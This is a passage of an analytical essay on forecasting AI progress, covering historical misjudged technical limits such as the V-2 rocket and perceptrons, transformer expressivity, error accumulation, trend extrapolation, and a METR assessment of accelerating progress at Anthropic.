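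The year in the title has caused a similar confusion. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median dates, by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. In an invented example, the chance of arrival is 5% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The median is later because progress can be delayed by decades but can't come much sooner than next year.

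Alexander (2025) wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the scenario, and that the other authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors thought there was about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. On that reading, if superhuman AI arrived in 2029, the story would not have come true, but this would not show that their forecast of the date was badly wrong.

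## Whether the limits of one design predict the limits of a field

Scenario writers can include only designs that somebody has already described. Sceptics have the same difficulty, because they can study the existing design and show what it cannot do, but they cannot study a replacement that nobody has built.

Their argument usually has the form "design D cannot do X, so X is far off". It needs a further premise, that no fix to D and no alternative design will do X soon. Let p be the chance that D as it stands does X by a certain date, and q the chance that a fix or an alternative does X by then if D does not. The chance of X by that date is

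p + (1 − p) × q

If a proof shows that a current design cannot do a task, the probability that extending that design will make it able to do the task is zero. The forecast is then the probability that a different design will do it, so someone who has the proof but has not considered other designs does not have a forecast yet.

### The rocket that seemed too heavy

In the spring of 1943, British intelligence had reports that Germany was testing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Aerial photographs then showed what looked like one, about 45 feet long and nearly 6 feet across. R. V. Jones, who worked on scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, recalls in *The Scientific Intelligencer* that British experts estimated its weight at 80 tons. The only practicable rockets they knew burned cordite, a solid explosive, in a steel case. The whole case had to withstand the pressure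 of the exhaust gases, so even the best rockets available were half fuel and half steel. Moving that much steel would be pointless unless the warhead weighed about 10 tons.

The real rocket, the V-2, weighed about 13 tons and had a one-ton warhead. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, it burned about four tons of alcohol with five tons of liquid oxygen. Pumps forced the liquids into a combustion chamber, so the chamber had to be strong but the tanks could be light. The rocket equation shows how much this helps. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

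v = u × ln(M/m)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the weight at launch and m is the weight once the fuel has gone. If half the weight is fuel, M/m is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. For the V-2, M/m was about 13/4, which has a logarithm of 1.18. With the same exhaust speed, the V-2 would go 1.7 times as fast and, since range grows roughly with the square of speed, nearly three times as far.

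The wrong weight estimate misled people in opposite directions. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that the Germans would bother with anything so unwieldy and suspected a hoax. In October he still expected the rocket to prove a "mare's nest" and still pictured it weighing about 60 tons. Officials who believed in the rocket also believed it would carry a 10-ton warhead, and they calculated that one rocket an hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people. The 1,115 V-2s that fell on Britain over seven months killed 2,855, according to *‘The Other End of a Trajectory’* (Hall, 2019).

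A V-2 flew about 120 miles in October 1942, before the argument in London began. The idea of liquid fuel was also public. Hermann Oberth had published a treatise on it in Germany in 1923, and the American Robert Goddard had launched a rocket burning petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926. But British researchers had given the subject little attention, and Hall writes that military thinkers arrogantly assumed that if Britain had not developed a weapon, nobody had.

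Some British experts did better. According to Stuckey in *Rocket man*, the engineer Frank Smith was convinced by early 1943 that long-range rockets were possible. In late summer a fuel specialist called Lubbock learned about fuel pumps on a visit to the United States and sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket within days of his return. Ten of the eleven members of a committee then agreed that a rocket of the size shown in the photographs could carry at least a ton for 200 miles.

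The weight estimate took longer to correct. In June 1944 a test rocket crashed in Sweden, and officers who saw the wreckage noticed a pump that seemed to be lubricated only by the fuel. Jones and his colleagues recognised this as a sign of liquid oxygen. They picked out the agents' reports that mentioned liquid oxygen, discarded the unreliable ones, and found that the remaining five all described a light rocket. They told the War Cabinet to expect a 12-ton rocket with a one-ton warhead, while the experts still said a rocket that light was impossible.

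The German army had started with similar doubts. In January 1932 the head of its ballistics section reported that black powder was the only practical propellant for the moment. He was right, but he also let an officer named Walter Dornberger put three technicians and five mechanics to work on liquid fuel. Dornberger had more than a hundred staff by 1936, and the successful flight came in 1942. The British experts correctly described the limits of the rockets they knew, but they were wrong about q because they did not know that a large team had spent a decade on another kind.

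### Newcomb's flying machine

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb had made a similar mistake about aircraft. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, which halves the lift available for each pound. He concluded that a machine the size of a watch might carry a button, but a copy large enough for a person would never leave the ground.

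Alexander Graham Bell had objected that an inventor could change the model instead of enlarging it. Newcomb agreed and said his law applied only to machines of the same model. He also wrote that a wing could support any weight if it moved fast enough. Yet he concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce a practical flying machine. Arthur C. Clarke notes in *Profiles of the Future* (quoted at length in Arsov's *Quotes*, 2025) that Newcomb's essay became widely known at about the time the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to wings.

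Newcomb compared flight to three problems of Greek geometry that mathematicians had proved impossible: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting the angle. Even those proofs apply only to constructions with a compass and an unmarked ruler. With two marks on the ruler, a geometer can trisect any angle and double the cube.

### Perceptrons and a second layer

The best-known case in AI comes from *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold θ. Otherwise it outputs 0. It cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights a and b, the four possible pairs of inputs would require:

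| Inputs | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | a > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | b > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle requirements gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last row.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, meaning at least one is on. Another outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5, meaning both are on. A final unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is greater than 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is on.

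Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, and the multilayer perceptron dates from 1967, but researchers lacked a good general way to train one. When a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, a small change in a weight usually doesn't affect the output, so a training algorithm has little information about how to adjust the weight. Minsky and Papert judged intuitively that adding layers would be fruitless.

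Researchers eventually replaced the jump with a smooth curve, which lets an algorithm work backwards through the layers and calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method, backpropagation, widely known in 1986. A forecaster in 1969 who expected little from neural networks for ten years would therefore have been right, though the XOR proof alone was no reason to choose ten years over two or fifty.

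### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words in parallel. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work whether the input has ten words or ten thousand. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences. A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps, and that stores its numbers with realistic precision, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰.

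A function is in TC⁰ if a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute it, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Keeping track of cups is a simple task that probably lies outside this class. Five different cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time, n times in all. People find the final order by working through the swaps one at a time. Theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for every n, although they have not proved it. The weakness also showed up in practice when GPT-4 failed at reasoning problems that researchers had based on results of this sort.

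A model that can write before it answers can track the cups easily by writing down their order after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so a few layers can compute it, and after n lines the model has the answer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much such steps add in general.

| Steps written before answering an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
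|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can, such as following the cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n |

One proof shows that, for every step it writes, a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps, however many layers the circuit has.

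These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised kind of attention, and they expect that running a large model for so many steps would often cost too much. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting the theory to the behaviour of real trained models is a central challenge.

Most of these proofs appeared when the fix was already in use, which matters to a forecaster as much as the theorems do. Researchers had published a "scratchpad" for intermediate steps in 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. The theory also narrows Lunt's argument that the structure of LLMs restricts them to shallow thinking. Lunt is right that a model can do only so much work before choosing its next fragment of text, but a long chain of thought removes that limit on what the model can compute. Lunt's remaining claim is the weaker one that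 words are an inefficient way to store unfinished ideas.

### Errors that add up

LeCun, who wants to replace LLMs with world models, has used a formula in his lectures to argue that long answers are bound to go wrong. Suppose each fragment of text has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n fragments is correct is

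(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%.

The weak point is "for good". If the model, or a program that checks its work, catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the chance becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of errors caught | Chance of a correct answer (e = 0.01, n = 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

In this model, the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct is about 0.69 / (e(1 − c)), so halving the rate of uncaught errors doubles that length. If uncaught errors per hour of work halved every four months, the formula would predict a time horizon that doubles every four months. LeCun's calculation describes the difficulty of long answers at a given error rate, but the dispute is about how quickly that rate can fall.

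Two developments have reduced the accumulation of errors. Reasoning models often go back and correct a step as they work, and developers have connected models to programs that can test the result. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how much checking helps. To have an even chance of getting all 17 million lines right without any checks, a model would have to make fewer than one error in about 25 million lines. With Lean checking the proof, the model could try again whenever a step was rejected.

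The formula is more worrying for work that is hard to check. A model that reviews its own business plan may make the same misjudgement twice, so c could be low however long it thinks. This fits METR's finding that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

### Running out of text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably run out of high-quality text by 2026. Two years later they estimated that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion fragments and that developers would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The training set in LeCun's comparison of LLMs with children has 20 trillion fragments, a fifteenth of that stock. If training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from that size, they would reach the full stock in about three years.

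The scaling law shows why this seemed so serious. If the amount of data D stops growing, the term B/D^β stops shrinking, and the loss cannot fall below

E + B/D^β

however large the model becomes.

Laboratories responded by reusing good text, training on text that other models had written, and above all doing more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so developers need problems and ways to check the answers, but much less new human writing.

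The forecast about the stock of text may still prove accurate. Villalobos and colleagues had discussed synthetic data as a possible way to overcome the shortage, so it was readers who were mistaken in treating a forecast about one input as a forecast about AI. The shortage still affected the direction of progress, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

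### Forecasts that fixed what AI can do

Some forecasters build a limit into their calculations, without claiming that AI has reached one, by keeping the list of AI's abilities fixed. Frey and Osborne did this in 2013 when they assumed that a programmer would always have to write the rules. Erdil describes how economists later made the same mistake with newer systems. Between 2012 and 2019 the most successful systems learned from labelled examples and were good at prediction, so a popular book called them "prediction machines" and forecast an economy in which prediction became cheap. The book did not anticipate chatbots or programs that write code.

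Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. The table doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on growth shows how such an assumption affects a number. Acemoglu combined four figures:

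- LLMs could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, measured by wages.
- Automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those cases, a share that came from a study of computer vision.
- It would reduce labour costs by about 30% where firms used it.
- Labour made up about half the cost of the tasks.

AI would therefore lower costs by 15% (0.30 × 0.50) on 4.6% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23). Multiplying these gives Acemoglu's estimate of a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% saving into a 17.6% rise in productivity (1/0.85 ≈ 1.176).

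The arithmetic is sound for what Erdil calls "LLMs, but better". But the first two figures depend on what AI could do, and what it cost, when the researchers measured them. If AI affected 60% of tasks and was worth using for 80% of those, the same calculation would give 0.60 × 0.80 × 15%, or about 7%. These higher figures are only an illustration, and Acemoglu's estimate could still be about right if firms adopt AI slowly.

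Erdil accepts that past rates of progress are often a good guide for tasks AI can already do at some basic level. He objects to relying on them for tasks AI cannot do at all, because there is no useful trend to extend. He expects most of the future economic gains to come from these tasks.

### Limits that held

Processor clock speeds rose about 30-fold in the 1990s, to around 1 gigahertz in 2000. Two more decades at that rate would have brought them to about 900 gigahertz. They reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors now run at only about 6 gigahertz.

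The reason was heat. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Shrinking transistors by a factor of s cut C by that factor and let engineers raise f by the same factor. As long as they also lowered V by a factor of s, each transistor used s² times less power. The same area held s² times as many transistors, so the heat per unit of area stayed the same. By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because the transistors leaked too much current when switched off. Continuing to raise the clock speed by a factor of s with each new generation would then have multiplied the heat per unit of area by s².

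Thousands of engineers worked on this problem without restoring the old trend in clock speeds. They put more processors on each chip instead, and computation per dollar continued to improve. The limit was therefore important for forecasting clock speeds but almost irrelevant for forecasting total computation. Programs that had to run one step after another benefited much less from the extra processors.

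Fusion power is a harder case for optimists. The Sun shows that physics permits fusion, and researchers have tried several quite different designs, including magnetic chambers of various shapes and powerful lasers. Yet no fusion plant supplies a grid, more than 70 years after the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

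### Where does the limit come from?

These cases suggest that forecasters should ask whether a limit comes from the design, the task or physics, and how many people are trying to get around it. A limit of the design can disappear as soon as somebody changes the design. If the limit comes from the task, every design will face it, though some may handle it better. Physical limits are permanent, but they often lie far beyond what anybody needs.

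| Limit | Main source | People working around it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of solid-fuel rockets | Design | More than 100 in Germany by 1936 | A liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1942 |
| XOR | Design | Few | A practical training method spread after 17 years |
| Transformers that answer at once | Design | Many | The fix was in use before most of the proofs |
| Errors that add up | Design and task | Many | Much weaker where checking is cheap |
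| Supply of training text | Training method | Many | Other kinds of training grew |
| Clock speed | Physics of silicon transistors | Thousands | Held, but chips did more work in parallel |
| Fusion power | Task | Thousands | No power plant after 70 years |

People often mistake a limit of one design for a limit of physics. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500. He concluded that a rocket to the Moon was "basically impossible". As Clarke points out in the passages Arsov reproduces, the fuel does not have to escape, because a rocket can burn many pounds of it near the Earth to send one pound away. Bickerton's calculation applied only to a projectile that carried all its explosive with it.

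Repeated failure can be equally misleading. Jones thought scientists were tempted to blame their own failures on some new law because genuine laws, such as the impossibility of signalling faster than light, had been successful. British laboratories spent 18 years trying likely materials for infrared detectors and found nothing that worked beyond a wavelength of about 1.8 microns. By 1944 the Germans had detectors that reached 3.5 microns using lead sulphide, a material the British had already tried.

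It can be hard to find out how many people are working on a problem. In 1943 the most useful evidence about rockets was the size of Dornberger's staff, which was secret. AI companies also keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider who sees no fix may be in the same position as the British experts. Walker (1967), in *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*, quotes Jones on how hard it is to overcome the prejudice that whatever "we have not done" must be "impossible or foolish".

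Fusion shows that progress depends on how quickly people can test ideas as well as on how many people are working. ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, began construction in 2010 and is not expected to start research operations until 2034. An AI laboratory can test many ideas on small models in a few weeks, though full-scale tests are slower and much more expensive. If results on small models carry over to large ones, this is a good reason to expect faster fixes in AI than in fusion.

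The historical cases are also a biased sample. Writers like Clarke collect sceptics who were wrong, and few people remember those who were right that an invention would not work. Clarke believed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough, but he was explicitly concerned with what would happen, not when. His principle would have given someone in 1955 reason to expect fusion power, which is still not in practical use.

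Some weaknesses of LLMs look much more temporary than others. LLMs don't keep learning while they work, but people do, so neither the task nor physics rules it out, and several research groups are trying to build models that can. A forecast that AI will still be unable to learn on the job in ten years needs a strong argument for why those groups will fail. A better design would do less to overcome the delays of slow laboratory experiments. It may help an AI choose a more useful experiment, but if the cells take three weeks to grow, the AI will have to wait just as a biologist does.

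## Whether trends continue when designs change

Computation per dollar kept improving after clock speeds stalled, because engineers changed chip designs. In the 1960s Robert Ayres, a physicist at Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, built a forecasting method on patterns like this one. A design usually improves along an S-curve, slowly while people learn to make it work, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. If a better design arrives in time, the best available performance keeps rising. Ayres drew an "envelope curve" along the tops of the successive S-curves and extended it to forecast future performance.

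Suppose each new design has a limit r times as high as the last one's, and a new design takes over every T years. The envelope then grows each year by a factor of

r^(1/T)

If r is 10 and T is 6, growth is 47% a year. The current design's limit does not appear in the formula, so a forecaster can ignore it as long as r and T stay the same, which is not guaranteed. If replacements start to arrive every 12 years instead of 6, growth falls to 21% a year.

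Particle accelerators kept reaching higher energies as their designs changed. The cyclotron, the leading design of the 1930s, drives particles round inside a large magnet with a voltage that alternates at a fixed rate. Very fast particles fall out of step with the voltage because of relativity. Engineers first modified the cyclotron by varying the rate to match the particles. They then built a different machine, the synchrotron, which guides particles round a narrow ring and needs no magnet as wide as the whole machine. Beam energy rose from about 1 million electronvolts in 1932 to 33 billion in 1960, an average of tenfold every six years.

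The curve has since flattened, though how much depends on the measure of energy. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached 6.8 trillion electronvolts per beam in 2022, a tenfold rise every 27 years since 1960. But it collides two beams head-on, and a single beam hitting a stationary target would need about 100,000 trillion electronvolts to make the same energy available for new particles. By that measure, energy has risen tenfold every ten years.

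Curves of travel speed failed more completely. In 1903 an electric railcar near Berlin reached 130 miles an hour. Aircraft and then rockets raised the record to about 24,800 miles an hour in 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon. The record had doubled roughly every nine years through three kinds of vehicle, and mid-century forecasters drew curves like this one that kept climbing. Extended to 2026, the curve would reach 2.3 million miles an hour, but no crew has gone appreciably faster than Apollo 10.

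Rockets quickly become more expensive as their final speed rises, because doubling that speed with the same exhaust speed means squaring the ratio of full to empty weight. Demand also limited how fast people travelled. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but most travellers preferred cheaper tickets, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s.

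### How far ahead a trend holds

A few examples chosen by hand cannot show how often trends last. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made thousands of forecasts from past prices and checked them against what happened next. They treated the logarithm of a technology's price as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the price, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each shock has a lasting effect, because each year starts from where the last one ended. The forecaster therefore projects forward the average yearly change in y from the past m years, starting from today's price rather than from a line fitted through the whole record.

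For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, squared. The τ comes from future shocks, which partly cancel one another. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average change, a mistake that repeats every year and eventually dominates. Taking square roots gives the typical size of the error:

| Years ahead | Error with 5 past changes | Error with 16 past changes |
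|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of prices. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because unusually good years tend to follow one another. The model matched the data once they allowed for this. They included cases where the trend changed direction, and concluded that such changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

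They also found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more. For fast improvers, the usual yearly fluctuation is about 0.8 times the yearly improvement. Given this ratio, the table, and the larger errors seen in practice, a five-year forecast based on 16 years of data would typically miss by about three years' worth of progress.

Farmer and Lafond's test favors trends because of how they chose the technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged this from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The results are therefore better evidence of how well one can predict technologies that keep improving than of how likely improvement is to stop.

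Extending a trend over cumulative production instead of time helps only a little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their forecasts would differ more if production suddenly stopped growing at its usual rate, which could happen in AI if companies cut spending.

### Sudden jumps

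The research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, looked for a different kind of failure, in which progress leaps ahead of its trend. By 2020 it had examined nearly 40 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and counted those of ten years or more.

Ten events each brought a century's worth of progress or more on at least one measure. They included the first atomic bombs and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. About a third of the trends contained a jump this large, and about half contained a jump of some kind. These shares are probably lower for technology in general, because the group looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Even in this sample, large jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of data.

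Progress may jump on one measure but not on another. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. A forecast of how much explosive energy one aircraft could carry would therefore have needed to be very different from a forecast of the cost of bombing.

### The bends of 2010 and 2024

Trends in AI have changed at least twice. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates of the computation used to train notable AI systems since the 1950s. They found that the amount doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, and about every six months after that.

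A 20-month doubling time means growth of 1.5-fold a year, which is also how fast computation per dollar has improved. So before 2010, training runs grew mostly because computers became cheaper. Deep learning gave researchers a reason to spend more, and growth rose to about fourfold a year. If that rate has continued, a forecast made in 2010 by extending the earlier trend would now be too low by a factor of about ten million. Extending the trend in the price of computation would not have produced such an error.

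AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The best model in June 2024 scored 130. At 6 points a year, the best score would have reached 142 in June 2026 and 162 in late 2029, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

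By AI Impacts' standard, the arrival of reasoning models was hardly a jump. OpenAI's o1-mini was about 5 points above the old trend, or less than a year of progress. A ten-year jump would have been 60 points, far more than the index gained between GPT-4 and Fable 5. When progress is this fast, a forecaster who watches only for sudden jumps would miss the change in the trend's slope, which was more important.

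Estimates of when AI progress sped up, and by how much, depend on the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

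Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the model with a single change of slope. It is therefore unclear whether the trend changed slope once in 2024 or began to accelerate continuously then, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The measure also had only about a year of earlier data, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

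### The speed-up at Anthropic

The trend may have bent again since October 2025, although Epoch's public record barely shows it. From December 2025 to June 2026, the frontier of the index rose at about 15 points a year, close to its earlier rate. METR's November report on Anthropic also covered models Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had estimated its own speed-up at 1.7-fold, and METR raised the figure to 1.9 after adding newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

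Mowshowitz quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval for the index, partly because METR also had to judge how well the index reflects real capabilities.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the rate has doubled and the 80% refers to the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and only slightly by doing research on its own.

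The acceleration may have other explanations. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or used an unusually large amount of computation for one generation of models. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It accepts that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The reliance on tasks that are easy to check could also exaggerate it. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates are still rising.

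Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether a new design contributed to the speed-up. The cause might be a better network, better training, or the same kind of work done faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a road map". METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion.

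### Where the gains in efficiency came from

If algorithms improve through thousands of small discoveries, the trend might be steady whichever design is in use. Older fields of computing seem to support this. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a survey by Grace of areas such as chess programs and physics simulations. Better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace considered the figures optimistic, because people are more likely to measure problems they are making progress on.

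Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries produced this gain. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy.

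Nearly all the improvements saved surprisingly little computation, less than half each, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 22-fold improvement in efficiency over the LSTM (long short-term memory), the main kind of recurrent network before the transformer. But a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

The transformer's advantage grew with size. At a fairly poor level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer. At a better level, which takes more computation to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate for a notable model's training run in 2023, though less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 took:

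| Change | Efficiency gain at this scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row refers to a correction made in 2022. Developers had been following a 2020 rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text, and researchers at DeepMind showed that the rule led to models that were too large for the amount of text.

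The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Epoch's estimate of the total is 6.5 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data and many unmeasured improvements could explain some of the difference. For small training runs, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding generous estimates for data and other changes.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. The result is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size, and few people have tried to tune large LSTMs well. Even when the researchers varied the difference between the designs' scaling rates by 25%, the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the measured gain. The study ends in 2023, so it excludes reasoning models, which are equivalent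 to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation according to another estimate it cites.

If the finding is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from running one invention, the transformer, at ever larger scales. Each year, later transformers became about 63% more efficient relative to an LSTM, only because developers trained them with about four times as much computation. The same models remained twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

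This means the algorithmic trend depends more on spending than forecasts of effective compute usually assume. The 63% figure implies that each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2. If companies stopped increasing their budgets and training computation grew only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage would grow by about 15% a year. A forecaster who lowered the assumed growth of computation but left the algorithmic rate unchanged would overestimate progress.

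*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computation. AI researchers could then discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has not reached that limit, since its progress sped up without faster growth in training computation. But computation was still growing, so the findings do not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

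A design could do worse than the transformer in a small test and better in a large one, which makes replacements harder to recognise. Laboratories can try many ideas on small models with little compute, but they may discard one that would have outperformed the transformer at a larger scale.

### How much the transformer has changed

Developers have replaced many parts of the 2017 transformer, including those that mark the order of words, keep numbers within a workable range between layers, and determine how each unit responds to its inputs. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by restoring older versions of these parts and an older training schedule. It was less efficient than a modern transformer, but it improved with scale at almost the same rate.

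Recent models whose weights anyone can download show larger changes. Many use a "mixture of experts", in which the network contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few for each fragment of text. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, has 397 billion weights but uses about 17 billion at a time. Gundlach and colleagues put the efficiency gain from this technique at about twofold.

Some developers have also replaced most of the attention layers. An attention layer compares each fragment of text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In Qwen 3.5, three out of every four layers instead keep and update a running summary of fixed size, much like the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced nine years earlier. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines attention with Mamba layers, which work in a similar way.

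The index's slope did not visibly change when this happened. Epoch AI gives Qwen 3.5 a score of 147, about the same as two other open Chinese models released that month. By contrast, developers kept much the same network for the reasoning models of 2024 but changed how they trained and used it, and the slope more than doubled.

A forecaster who asks whether "the current design" will last has to specify which part they mean. The structure of the layers has already changed considerably in some models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish theirs. The broader design has lasted, with a large network of stacked layers, usually including some attention, that learns first by predicting text. The evidence since 2017 gives little reason to think a trend will break merely because someone replaces a component, but a change in training can change the trend sharply even if every component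 stays the same.

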